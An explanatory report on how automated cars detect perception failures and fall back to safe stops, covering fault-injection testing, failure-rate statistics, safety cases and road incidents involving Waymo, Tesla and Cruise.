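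*Choosing the stopping place* limits what an attacker can gain by triggering an alarm. Unless a sensor detects an obstacle within braking distance, the car can slow down and continue to a shoulder or wide street that the developers already judged acceptable. Driving on also takes the car away from attack equipment fixed at the roadside. The laser in the 60 km/h experiment worked from up to 110 m away, and the example car covers that distance in 5.5 seconds at 20 m/s. Continuing to a chosen stopping place works only if the car can still perceive its route, and it is risky if the alarm is real.

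A *diverse fallback sensor* forces the attacker to manipulate another kind of signal. Radar can detect a vehicle that stickers hide from a camera. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues also lists radars that vary their frequency at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a matching false signal. These protections act before any trained model processes the data, so they don't depend on the model's robustness. But the fallback must be able to use the extra sensor by itself, because a shared fusion network may give it little weight.

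Fleet-level reporting can reveal a pattern that would not show in one car's data. Suppose 200 cars pass a junction each day and each stops there needlessly once in 10,000 passes. Three needless stops in one day would happen by chance about once in 750,000 days. Even across 10,000 such junctions, it would happen only about once in 75 days. Fleet reports can also reveal a silent attack, for example if 200 cars detected a stop sign yesterday and none detects it today.

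Such reports can't protect the first cars to arrive or show whether the cause is an attacker or an overgrown hedge. They can also be false. *All Vehicles Can Lie* assumes that any vehicle sharing data may be malicious, and even a car that isn't malicious will report a false obstacle if someone has fooled its sensors. If three reports automatically closed a road to the fleet, an attacker would need to fool only three cars. A temporary speed limit and a quick human check are therefore safer first steps.

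### How far a fallback can replace a robust model

The first reason to rely on the fallback is that robust models have limits. Even the specially trained sign classifier has no guarantee against one small patch for 40% of the test images. A fallback doesn't need to recognise the attack method, and it also helps with fog, dirt and broken cameras. Ganiuly and colleagues reduced crashes without changing the perception model. In the cardboard-box example, where perception was correct, only a change to the planning software would have helped.

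A fallback can't respond to an undetected attack, and vehicles in those simulations still crashed in 9.4% of runs with the slowdown. If a model is easy to fool, an attacker can also trigger the fallback with little effort, and every stop carries risk. Pavlitska and colleagues list only robust training and detection as defenses against crafted objects.

A fallback can probably make up for a model's lack of robustness better with obstacles than with signs. Lidar or radar can detect a person or a parked car without recognising it, so a simple independent check can catch many of the model's misses unless the attack also affects those sensors.

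Only the camera can read signs and traffic lights. A map can replace the camera for a permanent stop sign, but not for a temporary speed limit or the colour of a light. If someone manipulates one of these without causing an alarm, the car has no second source to check the camera against. The developer therefore has to make the model robust enough to withstand such manipulation, get the information from the road operator, or exclude places where the car depends on these signals from the operational design domain (ODD).

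## Testing the fallback and assembling the safety case

If the main perception channel of the 25 m/s example car fails once in 10,000 hours and the car drives 400 hours a year, it will need its backup about once in 25 years. Developers can't wait that long to test the backup, so they cause failures on purpose. They then combine the results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe on the roads where it will drive.

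Each test method leaves something open:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection in simulation | How the car reacts to thousands of chosen faults | Delays on the real computer |
| Fault injection with the real computer | Whether the backup takes over in time | How real sensors, tyres and brakes behave |
| Track tests | How the whole car stops | Rare situations, because each run takes time |
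| Shadow operation | How often the monitor raises an alarm in traffic, and where the car would stop | How other drivers would react to the stop |
| Road testing | How often ordinary failures occur | Failures too rare to occur during the test |

### Fault injection

To define a fault test, an engineer chooses the fault's location, type and start time, and a criterion for passing. In an example from *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a car with uncertain speed data must stay at least 5 m behind the vehicle ahead.

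In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault into Apollo. They generated 100 simulated scenarios for each fault type, and a search program varied the fault's details to find versions that made Apollo drive unsafely. They counted unsafe driving as a violation only if Apollo drove correctly in the same scenario without the fault.

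| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Displaced camera | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Missing lidar beams | 60.8 |
| Displaced lidar | 90.6 |

The program searched for harmful versions of each fault, so these figures don't measure how often real faults would cause a violation. Random versions caused fewer violations. The team tested a selection of the violations on a real car, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, it reproduced 60% of those involving a partly covered camera lens and 80% of those involving a displaced lidar. Because the example car relies on lidar for both its obstacle check and its fallback, it needs a monitor for lidar alignment as well as one for missing data.

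Tian and colleagues also counted it as a violation if Apollo blocked another road user or didn't reach its destination. A car that detected its displaced lidar and pulled off the road would therefore have failed the test. The study measures whether Apollo can keep driving normally, so testing a fallback requires different criteria.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information that the control software receives about nearby objects. Their simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights and collided in about 1% of 8,695 runs without injected errors and about 4% of 9,661 runs with them. Hiding objects multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and adding false ones multiplied them by 2.2. These ratios may differ elsewhere, because the team used one junction and a simplified controller. The method tests how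 the car responds to a perception error whatever its cause, but it leaves the sensors untouched and so bypasses any monitor that checks them or the image.

Developers need the real onboard computer to measure delays. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, in which an onboard computer runs the driving software while a simulator supplies the sensor data. The car completed its overtaking task in 97% of runs with 1% of camera images missing, 88% with 2% missing, and 55% with 10% missing.

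Those results show a weakness in the example car's monitor, which waits for three failed checks in a row. At ten images a second with 2% missing at random, three in a row go missing only about once every 3.5 hours. The car could therefore drive noticeably worse for hours before its fallback started. A monitor that counted missing images over several seconds would react sooner.

Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write fault tests and estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. With 10% of images missing, the car succeeded in 62% of the generated overtaking tests and 55% of those that engineers had prepared, so the generated tests may be slightly too easy.

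### What to record in each test

*AVFI* (2019), an early fault injector for automated vehicles, measures the time from a fault to the traffic violation it causes. Developers can use the shortest of these times to check the fault-tolerant time interval they calculated from speed and sensor range.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a fuller record of fallback tests. For each fault and set of conditions, it includes the times taken to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and reach the minimal risk condition, as well as the stopping place and the success rate with a confidence interval. They then compare the intended fallback with the one that the tests support. A car designed to pull off the road may only be able to stop in its lane where the shoulder is blocked, in which case the developer has to qualify the claim,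 test further or exclude that road.

Their definition is too strict in requiring the car to reach a minimal risk condition or safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. That interval is 0.9 seconds for the example car on a wet road, but reaching the shoulder can take 25 seconds. ISO 26262 allows emergency operation in the meantime. An assessor should check whether the backup takes over within 0.9 seconds and whether the car reaches its stopping place within the 60-second limit.

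### Scenario tests, coverage and shadow operation

A scenario test can expose a problem even when the system passes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Autoware never hit a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane, but whether Autoware stopped depended strongly on how far left or right the vehicle was. All three runs of each case gave the same result, with stopping distances that differed by at most 11 cm. A tester would therefore learn more by moving the obstacle than by repeating an identical scenario.

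*Situation coverage* measures how many of the relevant combinations of conditions a team has considered or tested. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply it to camera problems. They sort 22 factors, such as scratches and low light, into five groups and list the possible combinations within each group. The groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million. Testing all of these on one simulator, at one minute per test, would take 153 years, so the team has to choose which combinations matter most.

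The grid also leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or the number of dropped images, although dropped images sharply reduced overtaking success in Yuan and Kurdahi's tests. It treats "malicious attacks" as either true or false, so one test with one sticker could fill the cell for every possible attack.

High coverage doesn't guarantee finding more faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), researchers planted seven faults in a simulated car. Coverage-driven testing found an average of 5.05 faults per map and random testing found 4.50, but the difference wasn't significant. The coverage grid is more useful for showing which situations haven't been tested.

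Track tests are too slow to cover a large grid of test cases, but they can show whether the simulation is realistic. A team might switch off the example car's main computer at 25 m/s on a track. If the car needs 110 m to stop and the simulation predicted 96 m, the team has to correct the simulation and repeat the affected tests.

In *shadow operation*, the fallback software runs while a human or the main system drives, and it records what it would have done. If it chooses a stopping place once a minute, 1,000 hours of driving produce 60,000 choices. Engineers can look for stretches of road where it repeatedly chose a dangerous place to stop. They can also count false alarms in real traffic without stopping the car.

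### How much driving would prove a low failure rate

Suppose failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

*λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains what such a bound means. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what was known before the test.

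To show a failure rate below one per 100 million hours (10 FIT), developers need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to accumulate them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

*Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduces this to 69 million miles in one example by using conservative Bayesian inference. This method starts from a limited prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and then makes the least favourable assumption consistent with it. The reduction depends on that belief,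 so an assessor has to check the evidence for it.

Developers can also measure the fallback's failure rate per use. If the fallback starts at most once in 10,000 hours, including false alarms, and fails at most once in 10,000 uses, it fails at most once in 100 million hours. By the same formula, to show both rates developers need about 30,000 hours of driving in which the fallback never starts and 30,000 injected faults that it handles correctly. At one minute each, the fault tests take 500 hours.

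This is far more practical, but confidence in the combined claim is guaranteed to be only 90%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The injected faults also have to resemble real ones. The calculation leaves out failures that no monitor detects, because they never trigger the fallback.

### Why the bound says nothing about an attacker

A failure rate averages over situations that arise by chance. Suppose a certain pattern on a lorry always makes the car miss the lorry, and the car meets that pattern on average once in a billion hours. 300 million hours of testing would have a 74% chance of never including it. An attacker who knows the pattern can print it and cause the failure every time.

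Security tests have to search for the worst case. The manufacturer can give a skilled team full knowledge of the perception system and its defences, and record how long the team needs to find an attack that works on a moving car. Finding nothing in three months suggests that such an attack takes considerable effort, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and a new attack method could change the result.

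### A safety case for the example car

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* consists of facts such as test results, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The top claim for the example car could be: "If perception fails or reaches its limits at up to 25 m/s on the approved roads, the car continues or stops without unreasonable risk." Three further claims support it:

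| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car detects a dangerous loss of perception within 0.3 s | Detection rates for each type of fault and weather; false alarms counted in shadow operation | The model and the lidar check both miss a pedestrian, so there is no alarm |
| Transition: the backup takes over within another 0.4 s and can drive to the stopping place | Takeover times on the real computer; formal verification of the switching logic; tests of shared causes | The fog that disabled the main channel also disables the backup |
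| Final state: the car stops where the remaining risk is acceptable | A survey of stopping places on every approved road; shadow operation; track tests | The car stops in the fast lane just past a bend |

The evidence has to support the specific claim being made. If none of 3,000 takeovers takes longer than 0.4 seconds, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers will exceed that time. An average of 0.35 seconds would not support that claim, because some takeovers could still last a full second.

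The claim that the final state is safe is probably the hardest to support. A record that the car stopped is not enough, because it may have stopped in a dangerous place. If the car stops in its lane, the developer could show that following drivers can see it from far enough away to stop. A driver at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 158 m to stop. The developer has to exclude roads with shorter sight distances from the system's operating domain unless they have a shoulder.

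An attacker could defeat all three claims at once, so the safety case needs a separate claim about manipulation, supported by the threat analysis and the security tests.

### What UL 4600, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a whole autonomous product. Shinde and colleagues describe it as a non-prescriptive framework for evidence-based arguments, including those about fallback performance. The developer of the example car can use it to help build the overall case, but still has to justify figures such as the 0.4-second takeover.

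AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance on the safety case for a trained component. Its first author, Hawkins, also wrote the BSI stop-sign example. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe AMLAS as having six stages, with the model's safety requirements developed in the second. For the example car, AMLAS would structure the evidence on how well the model detects obstacles. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that AMLAS concentrates on development, relies on manual work and doesn't fully cover models that adapt during operation.

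ISO/PAS 8800 connects the model's safety case to the automotive lifecycle. It requires a list of known insufficiencies, which an assessor can also use to find counter-arguments to the safety case. If the list includes poor detection in thick fog, the assessor can ask for the monitor, fallback and test results that address it.

### What a change to the model reopens

*Certified Control* notes that developers lose their statistical evidence from past driving as soon as they change the code. A million cars, each driving 400 hours a year, collect 100 million hours in three months. If the manufacturer updates the model every three months, even a perfect record only gives each version's failure rate an upper bound of three per 100 million hours, which is three times the target. To carry over earlier hours, the manufacturer has to argue that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

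*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local re-assurance if the component still meets its interface contract. For a perception model, that contract would have to cover errors as well as data formats, because a retrained detector can output object lists in the same format but miss different pedestrians, including some that the lidar check also misses.

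The update therefore requires reassessing the claim about attacks and the detection claim, including the monitor's detection rate and the objects that both the model and lidar miss. The backup's takeover time may still be valid if the new model doesn't slow the computer, and the survey of stopping places remains valid if the roads and the speed don't change.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking in advance the claims that a change could affect. Software can repeat checks that need few resources, such as formal verification, while people review the claims with the greatest consequences. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds sensor recalibration, firmware updates and larger operating areas to the changes that need an impact analysis. It also warns against releasing an update merely because it improves the average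 benchmark score.

### Criticism of safety cases

A team that wants to release a car may look mainly for evidence that the car is safe. Chen and colleagues list this *confirmation bias* among the remaining problems of Assurance 2.0, a method designed partly to counter it. Developers using Assurance 2.0 call counter-arguments *defeaters*, and have to refute each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. This makes omissions easier to see, but a team that overlooked a hazard in its argument may also leave it out of the defeaters. People outside the project should therefore write some of the defeaters.

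Chen and colleagues also observe that some teams write the argument to document decisions they have already made. If a team starts the case during design, it can still respond to a defeater such as "both channels use the same clock" by adding a second clock.

Independent review can be weak if the reviewer sees only the evidence the manufacturer selects. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check that each safety case is complete and its evidence is authentic. These checks would help most if the reviewer could also choose faults and run tests that the manufacturer hadn't prepared for.

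Lee and colleagues also object that traditional safety cases assume predictable systems that stay the same after approval. The objection applies more to the generative AI they discuss than to a perception model that stays fixed between updates. But conditions on the road still change after release, so the manufacturer has to keep checking the assumptions in its safety case.

### Questions for the assessor

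| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which dangerous perception errors cause no alarm? | "None" |
| What was the slowest takeover, and on which computer? | An average, or a result from simulation alone |
| What could disable both channels at once? | "Nothing, they run on separate computers" |
| What counted as a pass in the fault tests? | "The car stopped", with no record of where |
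| Where on the approved roads is there no acceptable stopping place? | The team has no list |
| Which version of the model produced these results? | "The previous one, but the new one scores higher" |
| Who tried to defeat the argument, and what did they find? | Only its authors, who found nothing |
| What happens if an attacker knows the whole design? | "That is very unlikely" |

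## How fallbacks have performed on public roads

Regulators, companies and journalists have documented several cases in which an automated car or driver-assistance system reached its limits in traffic. The failed step varied from case to case. The explanations published so far involve ordinary errors, not attacks.

| Case | Step that failed | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars on closed freeways, April and May 2026 | Perception, and possibly the choice of manoeuvre | Drove into construction zones at speed |
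| Tesla cars in glare and dust, under investigation since October 2024 | Detection of the failure | Drove on with a late warning or none |
| Cruise car in San Francisco, October 2023 | Choice of manoeuvre | Pulled over with a pedestrian underneath |
| Waymo cars in the San Francisco power outage, December 2025 | Stopping place | Waited for remote help in junctions |
| Driverless cars near emergency scenes, 2026 | Perception in some cases, stopping place in others | Drove into scenes or blocked ambulances and fire engines |

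### Closed freeways that the cars didn't recognise

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described 13 events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active roadworks by driving between the cones that closed the adjacent lane.

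Waymo says the Phoenix cars didn't recognise the closures. For the Bay Area cars, it says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the system didn't recognise the zone, the zone couldn't have triggered a fallback, and a better detector would fix the problem. A better detector wouldn't help if the system recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher, because the error was then in planning.

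Waymo's filing mentions no crash or injury. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to an account by a Bay Area couple who said their car sped through a construction zone with police following it.

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. This didn't prevent the seven events in May, when the cars entered closures by a different route. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began updating them on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

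The new software is better at recognising construction zones and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, a degraded mode mild enough to use when detection is uncertain. Waymo now also identifies planned closures in advance, which gives the cars a second source of information when they miss a sign.

Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day because they ran the same software on the same roads. A fleet's errors can therefore cluster, which an average failure rate per car doesn't show.

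This was Waymo's second recall in just over a month. According to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), the first covered about 3,800 cars that could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits. That recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. In that case too, the car kept driving when it should have stopped.

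### Poor visibility that Tesla's software didn't detect

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver is the fallback. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from the system and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

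NHTSA opened an investigation of this monitor in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Examples include glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

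A warning just before impact comes too late for a driver to act on. At 25 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 m to stop, so to avoid a stationary vehicle she needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before she would reach it. A driver who has been relying on the system and has to look up first needs more time.

The detector and the monitor probably fail together in these conditions because both depend on the same cameras. Radar would have given the car a second way to detect the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception.

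Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of such crashes, and it is analysing six further incidents.

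In July 2026, NHTSA demanded measurements from Tesla that an assessor of any runtime monitor would want (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). They included the time from when the view is first obscured to when the system recognises it, from then to the driver alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system can't recognise, and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

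NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between misses and false alarms, specifically what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes affected the number of misses. Another question is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Even a monitor that detects fog perfectly can fail as a safety measure if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

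The investigation was still under way when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described a crash on 13 October 2026. A Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which, if true, means the person responsible for the fallback was asleep. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part.

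### Moving off after a correct stop

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Perception had worked up to the first impact. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car couldn't have predicted the collision between them, but that its sensors registered it and the car slowed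 slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her.

The dangerous errors came afterwards. According to Fox Business, Exponent's report found that the system didn't detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, so it followed the programmed response of pulling over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop.

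The car should not have decided to pull over based on a single classification of the crash, without separately checking that the space around and under the car was clear. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a scrape with another car. But if dragging a person is, say, 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. That chance was far higher just after the car hit a pedestrian it had been tracking.

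This might still have happened under the EU rule that a car may leave its stopping place only after a check confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. A self-check based on the same wrong classification would have passed. The check needs independent evidence, such as a camera that covers the ground beside the wheels or a person who looks at the images before the car moves.

Cruise's reporting of the crash made the consequences worse. By the next morning, the company's leadership and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to Luu's summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise. But in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, Fortune (2024) reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission.

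Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November 2023 to change how the software responds after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its employees. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A human can also restart a car that was right to stop. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote operator for help. The operator gave it wrong information, and the car drove past the bus, according to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz that describes the federal investigation. Waymo had recalled its cars the previous month for passing stopped school buses. A software fix doesn't help if wrong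 information from an operator can make the car reverse a correct decision, so a safety case should cover wrong answers from operators as well as late ones.

### Waiting for answers in the San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of these that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm its decision first. The outage caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

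The cars stood in traffic while they waited. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes cars that stalled in intersections and blocked main roads, and cites at least one city official who said that they had impeded emergency vehicles. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately.

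Perception seems to have worked in this case, since the cars' difficulty was deciding whether to go. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That description fits the backlog, but the cars' design also contributed, because it let them wait for confirmation in the middle of a junction.

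Delays can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose 20 requests arrive each minute and the operators can answer 15. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help waits ten minutes. On a normal day with ten requests a minute, the same team would answer almost at once. Like a power supply that feeds both the main computer and its backup, remote assistance is a shared resource that a single event can exhaust.

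The outage also affected mobile networks. Waymo cited the backlog in its explanation, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo said most active trips were completed before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. Three days after the outage, it announced a fleet-wide software update to handle power failures better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). A convincing test of that update would simulate an outage with many cars and few operators, because one car would not create the queue.

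### Cars in the way of first responders

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked the street in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer then drove the car into a garage. Within 20 minutes, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in the corridor that emergency vehicles were using, according to Centrum.cz.

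NHTSA (2026) told all developers of driverless systems in a letter on 8 July that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States.

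NHTSA called this inability a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers therefore have to treat these scenes as known hazards rather than unknown scenarios (area 3 of the standard).

A car that has stopped safely for its passengers can still endanger people waiting for an ambulance if it blocks the ambulance's way. The car therefore needs to be able to clear the road after stopping, or someone else needs to be able to move it.

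Under rules California introduced on 1 July 2026, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone was at risk of injury. According to Centrum.cz, the rules are also meant to require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to clear their cars from a closed area within two minutes of an order. An ambulance at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km in two minutes, so such an order helps only if dispatchers send it early.

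Moving a driverless car manually may become harder. The Waymo car in Austin had a steering wheel, but Tesla's Cybercab has neither a wheel nor pedals. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* reports an Austin fire captain's concern that the touchscreen needed to move the car could fail because of gloves, sweat, a cracked screen or a loss of power. When the article was published, no Cybercab had reportedly obstructed an emergency response.

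NHTSA planned to meet the developers by the end of July. The law firm Hunton reports that at the end of that month the agency announced that its updated guidance would cover interactions with emergency responders, and launched a three-year, $5 million programme to gather data for performance standards. The agency's head told Stillman that officials want to finalise binding requirements before the end of the current presidential term (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

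The problem persisted in September. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* describes a hotel guest's video from 14 September in which an empty Waymo car and an Austin fire engine block each other at a driveway until a human supervisor intervenes. One video isn't enough to tell whether such incidents have become rarer since the letter.

### What low crash rates leave out

Operators answer such cases by pointing to their overall safety record, which is strong. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports Waymo's own figure of 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. If these figures are right, replacing human drivers with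 such cars prevents many more injuries than a few badly placed stops are likely to cause. The stops may also contribute to the low crash rates, since a car that stops when unsure avoids some crashes. A regulator who penalised every stop would encourage companies to build cars that take more risks.

But a crash rate covers all driving, and the fallback never starts in nearly all of it, so a much worse fallback would barely change the rate. Suppose human drivers have 4 reportable crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 1.28, or 68% fewer. Suppose also that the fleet's cars stop in a traffic lane 100 times per million miles, and that one such stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. If the number of these stops doubled, the fleet's crash rate would rise only to 1.38, still more than 65% below the human rate.

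Much of the harm also isn't a crash. A delayed ambulance, a blocked junction and a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone all count as zero. To assess the fallback, a regulator needs to know how often it starts, how often it ends in a bad place and how long the car stays there. The figures available for these cases are mostly counts without the denominators that would turn them into rates:

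| Case | Figure available | What a rate would need |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco outage | More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | The number of requests for help, the waiting times and the number of cars that stalled |
| Construction zones | 13 events, 3,871 cars | Freeway miles, or the number of closures the cars handled correctly |
| Tesla's visibility monitor | 9 crashes, about 3.2 million cars | Miles driven with FSD in poor visibility, and the number of alerts |
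| First responders | "Multiple instances" | The number of encounters with emergency vehicles and scenes |

The 7,000 crossings are the closest figure to a denominator for a failure rate. If 70 cars had stalled at dark signals, the rate would have been about 1%, which would suggest a shortage of operators on an unusually difficult day. If 700 had stalled, the rate would have been about 9%, which would suggest a flaw in the design.

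Remote help is also difficult to compare between companies because they have no common definition of an "intervention". Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the practice, found that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators vary widely. An intervention may be a click to confirm a decision at one company and a new route around an obstacle at another. A company could therefore lower its intervention rate by counting fewer events.

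Tesla's figures are also in dispute. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla in June 2026 of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the missing mileage data needed to calculate crash rates, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its submission confidential.

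Sometimes the public can't learn whether a fallback took place. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. The software may have detected a problem and stopped the car in a bad place, a faulty monitor may have raised a false alarm, or the driver may have braked, in which case the system did not fail. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three other fatal crashes in federal records that are also redacted.
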